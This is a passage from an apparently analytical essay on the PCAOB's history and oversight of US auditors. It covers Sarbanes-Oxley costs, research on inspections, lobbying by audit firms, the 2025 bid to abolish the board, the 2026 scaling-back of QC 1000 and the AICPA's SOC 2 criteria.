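In 2003 the SEC had estimated that the new duties would cost a company an average of $91,000 a year, not including the auditor's fee. Financial Executives International, an association of corporate finance managers, surveyed 217 companies in early 2005. They reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million:

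| Item | Average cost |
|---|---|
| The company's own staff | $1.34 million |
| Consultants, software and other outside costs | $1.72 million |
| Extra fees to the auditor | $1.30 million |

Without the auditor's fees, the total is $3.06 million, more than 30 times the SEC's estimate. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the SEC's figure was an average for companies of all sizes, while those in the survey had average revenues of $5 billion. Finance managers also had a reason to publicise high costs. But even a large correction for both would leave a large gap.

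The board created a lot of work for auditors even though it sold no audits. Its members had been appointed to prevent another Enron and would be blamed if one happened, while others would pay for any unnecessary tests. The auditors may also have added to the cost. They had just watched Andersen collapse and knew that inspectors would read their files, so testing too much was safer for them than testing too little. In November 2005 the board criticised the firms for spending too much effort on low-risk areas.

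Audit firms also followed the details closely. The SEC's *Comments on PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004) lists only two responses, from PricewaterhouseCoopers and Deloitte, to a follow-up proposal that adapted the interim standards to the new standard.

In 2007 the board replaced the standard with Auditing Standard No. 5. Auditors no longer had to give an opinion on the managers' assessment. They could concentrate on the controls whose failure would do the most damage and rely more on work by the company's own staff. In an SEC survey published in 2009, companies reported average total costs of $2.87 million before the 2007 changes and $2.33 million afterwards, a fall of 19 percent. Some of that fall may have come from experience rather than the new standard. Still, the board corrected an expensive mistake within about three years, less time than many ISO committees take to produce the first edition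 of a standard.

### Did audits get better?

The effect of a new auditing standard is hard to measure because the standard normally applies to every listed company at once, which leaves no unaffected companies for comparison. Inspections are easier to study.

Foreign companies listed in the United States must have audits that follow the board's standards, but for years China and several other countries didn't let the board inspect auditors on their territory. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported serious weaknesses in controls more often. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. The same written standards applied to both groups, so the standards can't explain the difference.

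Inspections under the new regime reached American audit firms at different times, and Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used this variation in a 2020 study. They found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits or losses once the regime covered a company's auditor. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, although it doesn't prove that the figures were more accurate.

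Stricter oversight also reduced the number of competitors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small auditors that left the market after the Act. These auditors seem to have been worse than average, since their former clients generally got better audits from the firms that replaced them.

The board began inspecting auditors while most of the AICPA's standards were still in force, so the first improvements probably came more from inspections, and perhaps from the limits on consulting, than from the change in who wrote the standards. Auditors in Gujarat also became more honest without any change in the pollution limits.

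*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) draws on financial auditing to argue for compulsory AI audits by professional auditors, with established standards and government oversight. An AI Audit Standards Board like the one Manheim and colleagues propose could supply the standards. The research on the PCAOB suggests that the power to inspect auditors' files would matter at least as much.

### What audit firms ask for

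Auditors can still comment on standards they no longer write. The board received 28 letters about AS 1000 from investors, academics, audit firms and others, and adopted the text largely as proposed.

In a 2012 paper, *The Auditing Oligopoly and Lobbying on Accounting Standards*, Abigail Allen, Karthik Ramanna and Sugata Roychowdhury examined the largest audit firms' letters to the board that sets accounting standards and compared the firms' complaints with an independent benchmark. As mergers and Andersen's collapse reduced the big firms from eight to four, the firms became more likely to object that a proposal would make accounts less reliable.

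This is the opposite of what one would expect if auditors simply wanted to please their clients, who tend to prefer flexible rules. The paper suggests that the firms had become more visible targets for lawsuits and politicians and, with fewer competitors, had less need to give clients what they wanted. However, the letters concerned rules for the companies' accounts, and auditors may behave differently when a proposal regulates the auditors themselves.

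In a 2026 letter about the board's plans, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, supported projects on fraud and auditor independence but opposed a new one on audit quality indicators, which are figures about a firm or a particular audit (CAQ 2026). It argued that these figures may have limited value outside discussions with a company's audit committee. It may be right, since numbers without context can mislead, but the figures could also help investors tell a good audit firm from a bad one. Lizzeri's model shows why a certifier might prefer to reveal less.

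### The plan to abolish the board

*Saved by the Byrd Rule* (Blocker, 2025) reports that Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill in May 2024 to replace the PCAOB with an office inside the SEC within a year. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a similar provision by 215 votes to 214.

The plan would have left much less money for the board's work, although it would not have given the power to set standards back to accountants. Flook (2025), in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*, reports that the SEC had set aside up to $100 million for its new duties, a quarter of the board's budget at the time, and that the bill would have banned the SEC from collecting the fee that funds the board. The SEC would also have had to renegotiate dozens of agreements on inspections abroad, including the one with China. With so few resources,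 the SEC might have had to rely more on drafts from the profession.

On 19 June 2025 the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision to eliminate the PCAOB changed policy rather than the budget, so it needed 60 of 100 votes instead of a simple majority, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. Hill (2025) reports in *Senate Republican Plan Would Cut CFPB Funds, Keep PCAOB* that Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee had dropped the provision by 27 June.

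The board survived, but the SEC changed its leadership and pay. Atkins pushed out its chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025. Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* that the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young, as chair in January 2026. The SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent. In *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*, Thomson Reuters expected the new leaders to reflect more of the auditing profession's views.

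None of this violated the cap on accountants, which limits only how many of them can sit on the board. The SEC chooses which accountants and non-accountants serve.

### The reviewer whom the firms didn't want

QC 1000 shows the difference the new members made. The 2024 version required any firm that audits more than 100 listed companies to have at least one outsider assess how it judged its own quality control. Audit firms and the US Chamber of Commerce objected strongly, partly because the requirement had not been in the original proposal. The SEC still approved the standard in September 2024, by three votes to two.

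In September 2026 the board removed the requirement. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that some firms had found it hard to recruit qualified people. Jeffrey Mahoney of the Council of Institutional Investors, who sits on the board's investor advisory group, wanted to keep some kind of independent challenge. He thought the board had exaggerated the cost by comparing the reviewer, whose duties were narrow, with directors of the largest listed companies. He also thought it had ignored the new risk from private equity funds buying into accounting firms.

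Logothetis replied that the outside reviewer would not have been independent enough. The audit firm would choose and pay the reviewer and could remove them, so the reviewer might want to keep the firm happy. A real safeguard would need someone else to control the appointment, which he thought would be difficult to arrange for private firms.

His argument is good, but it applies almost as well to audits themselves. A listed company also chooses, pays and can replace its auditor, though a committee of its directors has to handle this. If that makes a reviewer useless, the obvious remedy is to have someone else appoint the reviewer.

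George Botic, the acting chair before Logothetis, voted for the package but regretted this part of it. The board had considered keeping the reviewer only for the five firms with more than 500 listed clients. Botic doubted they would have much trouble with the cost.

The other changes also mostly reduce the firms' work. According to PCAOB (2026), firms may keep their quality control records for five years instead of seven, and can disclose less about the figures they publish on their audits. A firm that finds a fault in one audit must look for similar faults elsewhere only if the fault is serious enough to undermine an audit's evidence or conclusion. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reports that the SEC gave its final approval on 2 November.

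None of this proves that auditors have captured the board. The recruitment problem was new information, and the old version may have cost more than it was worth. But the firms had raised their main objections in 2024 and lost, and by 2026 the SEC had replaced most of the people who had made that decision.

### The international boards

A similar separation has taken place outside the United States. For decades, the International Federation of Accountants, which represents national bodies such as the AICPA, housed and funded the two boards that write international standards on auditing and on accountants' ethics. In 2020 a group of international regulators recommended moving both boards out of the federation and giving people outside the profession more influence on them. A new foundation took over the boards in 2023. The separation is less complete than the one Congress made, because the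 federation has continued to contribute money.

These boards also matter in the United States. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, calls the international standards "the baseline" for the AICPA's, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Set to Consider Draft Strategic Plan as Stakeholders Push Competing Priorities*. He says the differences from the PCAOB's standards are small but add costs and may confuse investors. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback* reports that the PCAOB will probably align its standards more closely with the international ones, and the September changes to QC 1000 already go in that direction. As the texts converge, the PCAOB's two-accountant cap will matter less compared with the membership of the international boards.

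### What the accountants kept

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act took away only part of the AICPA's power to set auditing standards. The institute still writes the standards for audits of most private companies, and its board approved a new standard on fraud in August 2026. The board is also considering guidance for auditors who use generative AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

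It also owns the criteria for SOC 2, the security report that many large companies demand from their software suppliers. Suppose the maker of the hiring program stores applicants' data for hundreds of employers. It hires an accountant to write one report for all of them instead of letting each employer inspect its systems. The report always covers security, and the maker can add availability, confidentiality, privacy, and whether the system processes data correctly. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the safeguards were suitable on a given day. A Type 2 report adds tests of whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

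Only licensed accounting firms may issue these reports. A security company, however skilled, can help an accountant with the tests but can't sign the report. The AICPA therefore writes the criteria for a service that only its own profession can sell, even though the subject is computer security, not financial accounts. The institute can reasonably answer that accountants have rules on evidence and independence and can lose their licences for breaking them, a safeguard most security consultants can't offer.

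Thousands of accounting firms can compete for the work, so the restriction doesn't create a monopoly like the one OSHA gave UL for some equipment. Competition may even be too strong if it leads to the quick and lenient audits Zeltser complained about. Buyers can also accept a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard on information security management, from certifiers outside the accounting profession. The PCAOB doesn't write the SOC 2 criteria or inspect SOC 2 work. The profession still relies largely on accounting firms reviewing one another's SOC 2 work, as it did for audits of listed companies when Deloitte passed Andersen.
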